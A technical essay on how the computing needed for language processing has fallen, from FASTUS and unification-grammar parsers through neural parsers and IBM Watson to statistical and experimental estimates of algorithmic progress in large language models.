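FASTUS did well partly because the task was narrow. Only about 10% of the text mattered, and TACITUS had spent much of its time reasoning about the rest. Appelt and colleagues say that FASTUS extracts information and does not understand text, and its mistakes support this. One report says that an attorney general was travelling with two bodyguards and that "one of them was injured". FASTUS took "them" to mean the police mentioned in the previous sentence. It also merged the attorney general's driver with Merino, the vice president-elect whose home had been attacked. The system had information that a vice president-elect is not a driver, but Merino's title was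 in a table that the merging step did not consult.

FASTUS processed more than 2,000 words a minute. Workstations of the time ran at tens of millions of instructions a second, so FASTUS probably used around a million instructions per word. The 8-billion-parameter language model uses 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, over 10,000 times as many operations. So for a narrow task, stored patterns can use several orders of magnitude less computing than a general language model, but people had to write them. The SRI team spent three and a half weeks on the terrorism patterns, and another subject would have needed new ones.

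### A learned store and a fixed amount of arithmetic

A language model also relies on stored regularities, but it learns them through training and they cover almost every subject. At the word "pen", the smallest Llama 3 starts with a list of 4,096 numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs. The list then passes through 32 layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, such as those for "toy" and "box", and a second block of arithmetic, which contains most of the parameters, adjusts the result using what it stored in training. By the last layers the numbers can reflect the playpen meaning. The model does not list the possible interpretations of a page and compare them. It does the same 32 rounds of work for an easy word as for a hard one, except that attention makes more comparisons as the text gets longer.

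The trillion possible combinations of a verb, its object and a further noun outnumber the model's parameters by more than a hundred to one, so training has to find regularities that cover many cases, for example that people wash clothes with soap, detergent and similar things. This partly answers Bar-Hillel's point about the chairs, because a model that has learned how numbers compare does not need to store "more than five" and "fewer than nine" as separate facts.

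Most of the computing moves from running the model to training it, which the developer does once. The model also needs memory to store what it learned. At 16 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes. The arithmetic for reading a text grows at most as the square of its length, so no such model can solve every hard case in a single pass unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. A model can still do some search when it runs by writing out intermediate reasoning, which lets it try one interpretation, reject it and try another, but it then has to process more tokens.

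The amount of knowledge a program stores doesn't determine how much arithmetic it must do. FASTUS looks up one entry out of 43,000 for each word. An ordinary transformer multiplies by nearly all of its 8 billion parameters for each token, including those that matter mainly for chemistry or law, even when the text is about a boy and his toy box. Designs that use only some of their parameters on each token already avoid some of this arithmetic. If a program could pick out the relevant thousandth of its store with negligible computing, it would do a thousandth of the arithmetic but still need 16 gigabytes of memory. None of the hardness results rules that out. But the program would have to find the relevant part before it had worked out what the sentence meant, and nobody has shown how little computing that would take.

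## The record of older systems: parsers, translation and IBM Watson

Worst-case bounds have been a poor guide to the speed of real parsers. *Relating Complexity to Practical Performance in Parsing with Wide-Coverage Unification Grammars* (Carroll, 1994) tested three parsing algorithms on a broad grammar of English and found that their exponential worst-case complexity had little effect in practice. Carroll concluded that making parsers faster would have to rely on measurement. Researchers have since often run old and new programs on the same computer, so that better chips don't affect the comparison. The largest gains measured directly in the cases that follow are about 150-fold.

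### A large English grammar on one computer

HPSG (head-driven phrase structure grammar) records far more about a phrase than just a label such as "noun phrase". Each phrase has a feature structure, a network of some 300 entries for properties such as number, tense and meaning. To join two phrases, the parser merges their feature structures. This operation, called unification, fails if any entries conflict. For example, "these" and "dog" can't be joined because "these" is plural and "dog" is singular. Most of the computing goes into unification and copying the results.

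In *Measure For Measure*, Oepen and Callmeier (2000) compared the parser and English grammar of October 1996 with those of August 1999 on the same 300 MHz Sun server. On just under 100 short utterances from conversations about appointments, the average time fell from 21.16 seconds to 0.14, a factor of 150, and memory use fell by about 98%. The newer grammar also covered more constructions, so the parser built three times as many phrases per utterance. Allowing for that, they estimated the gain at roughly 500-fold.

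*Efficient Parsing with Large-Scale Unification Grammars* (Callmeier, 2001) extended the comparison to January 2001 and reported that parsing time fell from 36.69 seconds to 0.24. The starting figure is higher because it includes the time the 1996 parser spent reclaiming memory. The speedup is again about 150-fold, and Callmeier estimated 700-fold after allowing for a grammar that now built 4.5 times as many phrases. Both adjustments assume that time grows in proportion to the number of phrases, which fits his data well.

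Much of the gain came from avoiding unifications that would fail. According to Callmeier, Karttunen and Kay had noticed in 1985 that when a unification fails, it is usually for a simple reason. The newer parser therefore first checks the few entries most likely to conflict, and attempts a full unification only if they agree. This "quick check", together with a table of rules that can never combine, raised the share of attempts rejected in advance from 51% to 95%.

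When a rule joins two phrases, the parser's speed also depends on which one it starts with. Many researchers had started with the head, the phrase that linguists regard as central. Starting with whichever phrase narrows the choice most cut the average time on a harder set of sentences from 1.47 seconds to 0.64. Rebuilding the feature structure of each half-finished phrase when needed, instead of copying it, saved about a quarter of the time on the appointment utterances.

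Some of the gain came from better programming. The new parser, PET, was written in C++ and managed memory more simply than the older parsers, which were written in Lisp. PET was 5.6 times faster than LKB, an older parser, with the same English grammar, although the two attempted about the same number of unifications. Oepen and Callmeier observed that Lisp parsers seemed to spend much of their time moving data rather than computing. The 150-fold gain would therefore probably be smaller if it were counted in operations.

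These methods speed up the search without discarding any possible parse, except that a cap on the number of phrases in the hardest test excluded about 50 of some 2,000 sentences. Oepen and Carroll (2000), in *Ambiguity packing in constraint-based parsing*, showed that an HPSG parser can greatly reduce its average work by storing interchangeable phrases once, much as the CKY algorithm does. PET did not yet use this saving.

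An improvement by a factor of 150 in four years is a factor of about 3.5 a year, but the starting point was programs designed for writing grammars, not for speed. By 1999 about half of the unifications that PET still attempted on the harder sentences succeeded, so even a perfect filter could have removed only the half that failed.

### Coarse grammars that prune for fine ones

A parser that needs only the most probable parse can save more by abandoning unlikely phrases early. Charniak, Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Multilevel Coarse-to-fine PCFG Parsing*, did this with four versions of one grammar, whose rules had probabilities estimated from newspaper text:

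1. The coarsest version has a single category for all phrases. The parser uses it to estimate, for every stretch of words, the probability that the stretch is a phrase at all.
2. It discards the stretches whose probability falls below a threshold. A phrase of two or more words that ends in a preposition, for example, is very unlikely.
3. It parses the sentence again with a version that separates phrases such as noun and verb phrases from those that usually modify something. It considers only what survived the previous round, and then prunes again.
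4. It repeats this with a version that has four main categories, and finally uses the full set and returns the best parse.

The first round alone removed 86.5% of the candidates it produced. Over all four rounds, the parser built 40.4 million phrases for the test set, compared with 392 million when it used only the full grammar. The F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 77.9 either way. Running time fell more than elevenfold, from 114,654 seconds to 9,998, but Charniak and colleagues suspect the first figure is too high because some machines were overloaded. The tenfold fall in phrases is therefore the safer estimate of how much computing the method saved.

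Pruning saves more when the final grammar is larger. In *Improved Inference for Unlexicalized Parsing*, Petrov and Klein (2007) built a grammar by repeatedly splitting categories in two and keeping the splits that helped, so that "the" and "this" might end up in different classes of determiner. Six rounds increased the grammar from 3,700 rules to 531,200 and raised F1 from 64.8 to 91.2. Without pruning, parsing 1,578 sentences with the largest grammar took 1,612 minutes. Pruning with each earlier stage of the grammar in turn cut this to 20 minutes with no loss of accuracy. Heavier pruning cut the time to 11 minutes but lowered F1 to 91.1.

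Pruning also reduced the extra time needed for greater accuracy. Without pruning, parsing with the largest grammar took 31 times as long as with the simplest, but with pruning it took only about three times as long, 20 minutes instead of 6. The pruned parser with the largest grammar was even faster than the unpruned parser with the simplest, which took 52 minutes.

The 80-fold gain from pruning is measured against an unpruned parser that few people would have used. Petrov and Klein also timed an existing parser by Charniak and Johnson, which already pruned its search with a coarse grammar. It took 19 minutes on the same sentences and scored 90.7. The new parser was slightly more accurate than Charniak and Johnson's but no faster, unless it used the heavier pruning.

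### One decision at a time

A transition-based parser skips almost all of the search. It reads a sentence from left to right and links each word to its head, the word it depends on. It keeps unfinished words on a stack and takes one of three actions at each step: move the next word onto the stack, link the top two words with the upper one as head, or link them with the lower one as head. Linking removes the dependent word from the stack.

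For "I saw the man", the parser moves "I" and "saw" onto the stack and links "I" to "saw". It then adds "the" and "man", links "the" to "man" and "man" to "saw", and finally marks "saw" as the root. That takes eight actions for four words, and any sentence takes two per word. A garden-path sentence can mislead a greedy parser of this kind much as it misleads a reader, but unlike a reader, the parser cannot go back and revise an earlier action.

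The hard part is choosing the right action. Earlier parsers looked up combinations of nearby words and grammatical categories in tables with millions of entries. *A Fast and Accurate Dependency Parser using Neural Networks* (Chen and Manning, 2014) reported that preparing those lookups took more than 95% of the running time in its tests. Chen and Manning replaced the tables with a small neural network that represents every word, category and link type as a list of 50 numbers. Similar words get similar lists, so the network can apply what it learns about one word to others like it.

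At each step the network combines 48 such lists into 200 numbers, which it uses to score the possible actions. A given word in a given position always contributes the same amounts to those numbers, so the program calculates them in advance for the 10,000 most common words. Based on the network's dimensions, this cuts the arithmetic for one action about 40-fold, from nearly a million operations to about 24,000. The measured speed rose only 8 to 10 times because fetching stored numbers and updating the stack also take time.

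On a 2.7 GHz Intel processor, the parser handled 1,013 sentences a second and linked 92.0% of words to the correct head. MSTParser, which searches for the best set of links over the whole sentence, had the same accuracy on that measure but handled only 12 sentences a second. MaltParser, a well-optimised greedy parser, handled 560 sentences a second with 89.9% accuracy.

The table lists these results. Each row compares two programs on the same type of hardware, but the machines and tests differ from row to row.

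| Comparison | Sentences per second, before | Sentences per second, after | Gain | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSG, 1996 to 2001 (Callmeier) | 0.03 | 4.2 | 150 | Broader grammar |
| Four-level pruning (Charniak and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.24 | 11, probably less | F1 77.9 for both |
| Pruning a split grammar (Petrov and Klein) | 0.016 | 1.3 | 80 | No loss, F1 91.2 |
| The same with heavier pruning | 0.016 | 2.4 | 147 | F1 falls to 91.1 |
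| Neural parser against MSTParser (Chen and Manning) | 12 | 1,013 | 84 | 92.0% for both |
| Neural parser against MaltParser | 560 | 1,013 | 1.8 | 89.9% rises to 92.0% |

The last two rows concern the same new parser, yet one gain is nearly fifty times the other. The larger gain measures how much less time the same accuracy now takes. The smaller one shows that most of the speed was already available to anyone willing to accept two more errors per hundred words.

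Comparing speeds across papers can suggest an even larger gain. In slides for their 2006 paper, Charniak and colleagues gave 0.7 seconds per sentence for Charniak's own parser. Eight years later, Chen and Manning's parser took a thousandth of a second, an apparent 700-fold gain. These two figures don't show how much of that gain came from software, because the parsers ran on different processors and the newer one produces links between words, while the older one produced labelled phrases.

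Parsing had also come to need very little computation. Chen and Manning's parser takes two actions per word, which comes to roughly 50,000 operations for a common word. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs over 300,000 times as many. But the parser does much less. It doesn't work out whether "pen" means a playpen, and at 92% accuracy it attaches one or two words wrongly in a typical 20-word sentence.

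### Translation on fixed hardware

Translation is a broader test, because a program has to choose word meanings as well as handle grammar. From 2018, a series of workshops on neural machine translation ran an efficiency task in which teams translated English news into German on specified types of rented server. The organisers measured speed, memory use and BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a human translation.

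The team behind Marian, a translation program written in C++, entered in both 2018 and 2019. It reported that its 2019 entries were up to 24 times faster on an ordinary processor, and up to 14 times faster on a graphics chip, than 2018 entries of similar or lower quality. Its fastest 2019 system on an ordinary processor was only a little over four times as fast as the fastest of 2018, but it also scored more than three BLEU points higher.

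The team gained speed by distilling larger models into small ones, storing numbers in 8 bits and simplifying the part of the network that produces the translation. The timings cover only running the finished translator, not training any of the models. Like a low loss, a high BLEU score can hide a single serious error, such as a wrong pronoun.

### IBM Watson

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is a famous example of language processing on expensive hardware. It ran on 90 servers with a total of 2,880 processor cores. For each clue, it generated many candidate answers, searched a large store of text for evidence about each one, and used a learned formula to estimate how likely the best one was to be correct.

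IBM's engineers said that an early version of Watson took about two hours per question on a single processor, while the full system answered in a few seconds. That speed came from dividing the work among 2,880 cores. At three seconds a question, those cores provide 2.4 hours of processor time, so the total computing had hardly changed.

In January 2014, when IBM set up a division to sell Watson, it said the system had become 24 times faster and 90% smaller, shrinking from the size of a bedroom to that of three stacked pizza boxes. Together, these figures imply a 240-fold gain in speed per unit of space. But they are IBM's claims about its own product, and physical size is a poor measure of computing because newer servers fit more computing power into the same space.

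The task had also changed. IBM was by then selling Watson for work such as advising on cancer treatment and reviewing insurers' decisions about medical care, and it did not say in its announcement how well the smaller machine would have played *Jeopardy!*. As with FASTUS, the narrower task may have needed much less computing. The 240-fold figure therefore combines the effects of software, newer hardware and possibly an easier task, and IBM did not disclose how much each contributed.

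## Statistical estimates from published language models

Researchers could test old parsers by running them on new computers, but retraining hundreds of old language models would cost far too much. Several groups have instead collected data on published models. They use each model's release date, estimated training compute and measured performance to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed performance has fallen. Most of their central estimates are a 3- to 20-fold reduction per year, but according to Epoch AI, the error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

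### Two ways to use the data

The simpler method tracks the least training compute needed to reach a given score. A researcher chooses a score, sorts the models that reach it by release date, and keeps each one that took less compute to train than every earlier one. If the models kept took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of 2023, 10²³ a year later and 10²² a year after that, the compute needed fell tenfold a year.

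The estimated contribution of software depends on the score chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, explains that an easy target makes software look unimportant, because early models could have reached it with somewhat more compute. A hard target makes software seem to account for nearly all the improvement, because early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it. This method also leaves few models to analyze, because it counts only those that set records.

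The other method fits one formula to all the models, with performance depending on compute and release date. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that this in effect averages over many different scores. But it needs a lot of data, and it assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### Loss on standard texts, 2012 to 2023

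In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted such a formula to models released between 2012 and 2023. They had usable data on 231 models, with losses measured on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers would not dominate the result.

They started from the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. They then replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow every year:

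N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of release, Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q are growth rates to be estimated. A model with N parameters and the software of year Y performs as well as one with N_eff parameters and the software of year Y₀. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (p + q) years. For example, if p were 0.4 and q were 0.64, it would halve about every eight months.

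Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula. They judged each by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. With their preferred variant, they estimated that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a reduction by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

The estimate has since changed slightly and become less certain. In a later version of the paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put the halving time at 6.1 months for the preferred variant and 7.5 months across all variants, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. They still summarise the result as a halving time of about eight months, or a roughly threefold reduction in computing each year. Parker Whitfill, whose criticism of the method is discussed below, found a bug in the code, but Epoch AI says the bug did not change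 the numbers much.

On the wider interval, a thousandfold cut could take anything from 17 months to nearly 19 years.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. The data don't show a gain of even 10,000-fold, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough to compare with much later ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models perform like much larger ones. The 22,000-fold figure is weak support for a thousandfold cut because it comes from extending a curve rather than comparing actual models.

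It is also hard to tell how much of the fall in loss came from software, because compute grew about a millionfold over those nine years. The formula cannot separate better algorithms from better training text, since both reduce the amount of text a model needs. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave transformers their own term, they estimated that the design improved performance as much as using 7.2 times the compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The top of that range is about 14 times the bottom, even for such a prominent change.

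### One scale for many tests

Loss on Wikipedia articles doesn't measure improvements from post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason before it answers. Test scores reflect them, but a test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assigning each model an ability and each test a difficulty. A model is expected to score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Fitting these curves to 1,324 scores gave GPT-4 an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65.

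To estimate software progress, they assumed that ability, C, depends on training compute, F, as follows:

C = k ln F + b

The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the software. The calculation has three steps.

1. Estimate k from models that share the same algorithms and training data, so that b is the same for all of them. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. Each unit of ln F is a 2.7-fold increase in compute, so tenfold more compute adds 0.168 × 2.3, or about 0.39, to ability.
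2. Subtract k ln F from the ability of each leading model to find its b, leaving out distilled models. Over time, b rose by 0.297 a year. This is how much ability would have improved if training compute had stayed the same.
3. Convert that improvement into compute. If an old and a new model have equal ability, then k ln F_old + b_old = k ln F_new + b_new. For software one year apart, F_old / F_new is therefore exp(0.297 / 0.168), or exp(1.77), which is about 5.9.

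The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year. The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year in total, so on this estimate better software accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement and extra compute for the rest.

The result is very sensitive to k, which rests on only twelve models from one company. The three families give quite different answers:

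| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A smaller k raises the estimate in two ways. It means that compute explains less of the improvement, which leaves more for software, and that the old software would need more extra compute to catch up. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

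Another estimate of k, from all the models together, gave 0.22 and a gain of only 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This probably understates software progress. Later models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the slope for compute includes some of the gain from software. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. The same data can therefore give 2.7 or 20, depending on how the analyst separates the effects of compute and software.

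As a check, they tracked the least compute that reached each level of ability. The gains ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They consider this approach quite unreliable and give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million times.

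### Catching up with an earlier model

Aaron Scher used the least-compute method for his main estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He wanted to know how quickly other developers can match an ability after someone first reaches it. This "catch-up" can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on text generated by the leading model.

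Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. He fitted a line for each multiple of five points on the index, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The twelve lines gave efficiency gains ranging from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. The median was 16 times, and an average weighted toward the score levels he trusted most was 57, which he rounds to 60.

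Much of the difference between Scher's median of 16 and his weighted average of 57 comes from the 45-point level. The six record-holders at that level were all released between February and September 2025, and they gave the 30,000-fold figure. The median is the safer summary because it stays close to 16 when that level is excluded, while the weighted average falls to about 25.

The line at 45 points starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. A commenter argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 were largely responsible for the results, and that their developers had used so much compute to make up for inefficient software. Scher repeated the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Missing data may still exaggerate the gain. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier,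 but Scher left it out because he had no good estimate of its training compute. If o1 took less compute than Grok 3, the line should start lower and fall less steeply.

Scher accepted two other objections as important limitations. Developers may increasingly train their models to do well on the tests, and test questions can leak into the training text. Either would raise scores without a matching improvement in ability. Newer models also tend to write out more reasoning before they answer, which shifts some of the computing from training to inference, which this method does not count.

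It also doesn't count the compute that a larger "teacher" model used to produce text for a smaller one. After considering other evidence, Scher expected catch-up of about 20 times in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200 times.

### When some developers have better software

A formula that depends only on compute and date treats all developers as having equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the estimates if a developer's choice of compute is related to the quality of its software.

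Suppose that tenfold more compute truly adds 4 points to a score and that better software adds 2 points a year. The old software would need 10^(2/4), or about 3.2 times, the compute to match software one year newer. Now suppose that compute grows tenfold over two years, so that scores rise by 8 points, 4 from compute and 4 from software. An analyst who sees only compute and scores has to learn the effect of compute by comparing models released in the same year:

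- If the developer with ten times the compute also has software worth 2 extra points, its lead is 6 points. The analyst credits compute with 6 of the 8 points gained over two years, leaving 1 point a year for software, and estimates a gain of 10^(1/6), or 1.5 times a year.
- If the developer with more compute has software that is 2 points worse, its lead is only 2 points. The analyst credits compute with 2 of the 8 points, leaving 3 a year for software, and estimates a gain of 10^(3/2), or 32 times a year.

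A summary of Whitfill's note, *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, reports errors of up to fourfold in either direction in a simple simulation, and "weak evidence" that the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is nine times too high. Ho takes this to mean that the growth rate could be nine times slower. Efficiency would then improve by a factor of about 1.13 a year instead of 3, and a thousandfold cut in computing would take more than fifty years. Whitfill calls this calculation speculative, but Ho still calls the critique potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

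Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed software to differ between developers. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their formula is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = constant + 0.789 log₁₀(F) + period + developer + remainder

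where s is the score after a correction for guessing and F is training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, and the developer term captures lasting advantages of particular companies. For models released from July 2024 onwards, the period term was 0.692 higher than for those released up to September 2023. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877 of a tenfold increase in compute, and 10^0.877 is 7.5. The compute needed for a given score had therefore fallen 7.5 times. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5 times a year.

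Mertens and colleagues give no interval for the 7.5-fold figure, but their standard errors imply a wide one. Moving the compute coefficient of 0.789 up or down by two standard errors, with everything else fixed, would change the gain to about 4-fold or about 50-fold. Nearly all the shared gain appeared by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, and none appeared after it. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain was only about 2.2-fold, and too uncertain to distinguish from no gain.

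Differences between developers were much larger. The most efficient companies, Microsoft and Nvidia, needed about 61 times less compute for a given score than a comparison group of small developers, while DeepSeek needed 2.3 times less. Models from the same company also varied widely. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. These figures support Whitfill's premise that software quality differs greatly between developers. Adding a fixed term for each company removes only part of the problem, because a company may use different amounts of compute for its better and worse methods.

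Some of these differences may come from errors in counting compute. The paper puts the training of DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 (about 6 × 10²⁵) FLOP, which matches the rule applied to all 671 billion of the model's parameters. But the model uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and applying the rule to those gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek may therefore be considerably more efficient than the 2.3-fold figure suggests.

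The same problem affects the study's results for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of these models' performance to compute. Their main comparison runs from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 and assumes that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train GPT-4.5. This is an outside estimate, eight times the figure for Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. When they exclude such estimates, the comparison ends with DeepSeek-V3 instead, and compute still appears to be the main factor. But if only active parameters are counted, compute grew about fourfold from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, not about eightyfold, so software would have to explain much more of the improvement.

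### A fifty-fold fall and an 8,000-fold fall

The study's largest reductions come from tracking the smallest training run that reached a modest score, 15% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guessing. Among major developers, the compute needed fell by a factor of 50, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The newer model scored slightly higher, 18.0% against 16.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute the fall about equally to shared progress and to company advantages. Including small developers raised the factor to close to 8,000.

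These figures far exceed the 7.5-fold shared gain, partly because they compare exceptional models rather than typical ones. If efficiency varies 41-fold even within companies, releasing more models makes it more likely that one will reach the target with unusually little compute, so the minimum can fall even when typical software does not improve. Adding hundreds of models from small developers makes such a result much more likely, and also raises the chance that errors in the compute data or training aimed at the test will produce an extreme result.

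The count of 10^21.4 FLOP for Minitron 4B also leaves out the teacher's compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model, the teacher, and then training the smaller model on the teacher's outputs. The 50-fold fall is therefore weak evidence about the compute needed to create that ability from scratch.

The estimates also vary with the subject tested. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company was 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have concentrated on mathematics. If so, average gains on broad sets of tests could overstate progress in reading ordinary language.

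### Ho's best guess and his doubts about it

The next table shows the estimates on a common yearly scale. Epoch AI's list of studies also includes one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who fitted a statistical model mainly to results from pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
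| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared gain on MMLU-Pro, 2022 to 2025 | about 3.5 times | not given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Ability across 38 tests | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Catch-up on an index of ten tests, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 57 times | 2 to 200, for his overall guess of 20 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest comes from loss on ordinary text and leaves out post-training, while the highest comes from test scores and includes models that learned from larger ones. The estimates also depend on the method used. Ho, Denain and colleagues got results ranging from 2.7 to 20 times a year from a single collection of scores. Several of the studies rely on the same estimates of training compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

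In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Unlike most of the studies' estimates, this one is meant to cover all training, including post-training. Ho did not calculate the figure and says it might change from one day to the next. One comparison in the same review suggests slower progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU than GPT-3, although the two took about the same compute to train. Using the relation between compute and scores in OpenAI's other models, Ho estimates that this gain amounts to 2- to 5-fold a year.

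Ho's best guess of 10 times a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs are not very different. At 3 times a year, the gain over six years would be about 700 times.

One explanation Ho suggests for such rapid apparent progress is better training data. Developers now filter their training text carefully and add text written by other models, which could account for much of the gain even if model designs have changed little. But some of the studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found rapid progress, so Ho is not convinced that better data is enough to explain it.

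His other explanation is that some methods save more compute at larger scales. Developers were increasing their training budgets throughout the period, so an unchanged design could seem to become more efficient every year. If this accounts for much of the trend, DeepSeek-V3's methods could save a great deal of compute at its own scale but far less at GPT-2's.

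## Controlled experiments: new architectures and better training text

Published models differ in compute, software and training text all at once, which is one reason the statistical estimates disagree so much. In an experiment, researchers can change one of these and hold the others fixed. Gundlach and colleagues did this with small models to find the sources of the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They varied the architecture and training methods but kept the text the same. In September 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that varied the text as well.

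### Undoing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, about two thousand times smaller than the smallest Llama 3. They replaced one component with an older version, trained the model again and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this kind of experiment an ablation.

| Component | Older and newer versions | Gain |
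|---|---|---|
| Position of normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers passing between layers in a stable range | After each block; before each block | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training | Stochastic gradient descent; AdamW | 1.67 times |
| Position encoding, which represents the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal; rotary | 1.44 times |
| Activation function, a simple non-linear step inside each layer | GeLU; SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
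| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm; RMSNorm | 1.09 times |
| Schedule for shrinking the adjustments as training goes on | Three schedules from the past decade | under 1.05 times |

Each of these gains is less than twofold, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. The team built a "Retro" transformer that kept the newer optimiser but undid the other changes all at once. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro version. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

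Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably work worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes. The measurements are also somewhat sensitive to method. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but the same gap is 2.7 when measured from individual training runs.

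The experiments left out some changes that are hard to test on small models or to compare by loss. For these, the team used estimates from other papers: about 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only some of their parameters on each token), 3 times for better training text, and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives 75.8, about 1/290 of 22,000. Even 75.8 may be too high, since it assumes that the gains multiply. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also doubts the 1.6 estimate. He believes it comes from running several languages through a tokeniser built only for English, and he cites a comparison in which a recent tokeniser compressed text only 0 to 15% better than GPT-2's.

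These small gains apply to very weak models. The team compared compute at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 200, so it has little chance of working out that "pen" means a playpen. The important question for language understanding is whether the gains are larger for better models.

### Two curves with different slopes

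To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 29 million, and tuned the size of the training adjustments separately for each architecture. They then fitted a scaling law to each:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss for this text, a collection of web pages called C4.

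| Model | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the part of the loss above 1.9 falls along a straight line as compute grows, and α gives the slope. If two lines are parallel, the horizontal distance between them is constant, so the better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. The transformer's line is steeper than the LSTM's, so the factor it saves grows with scale.

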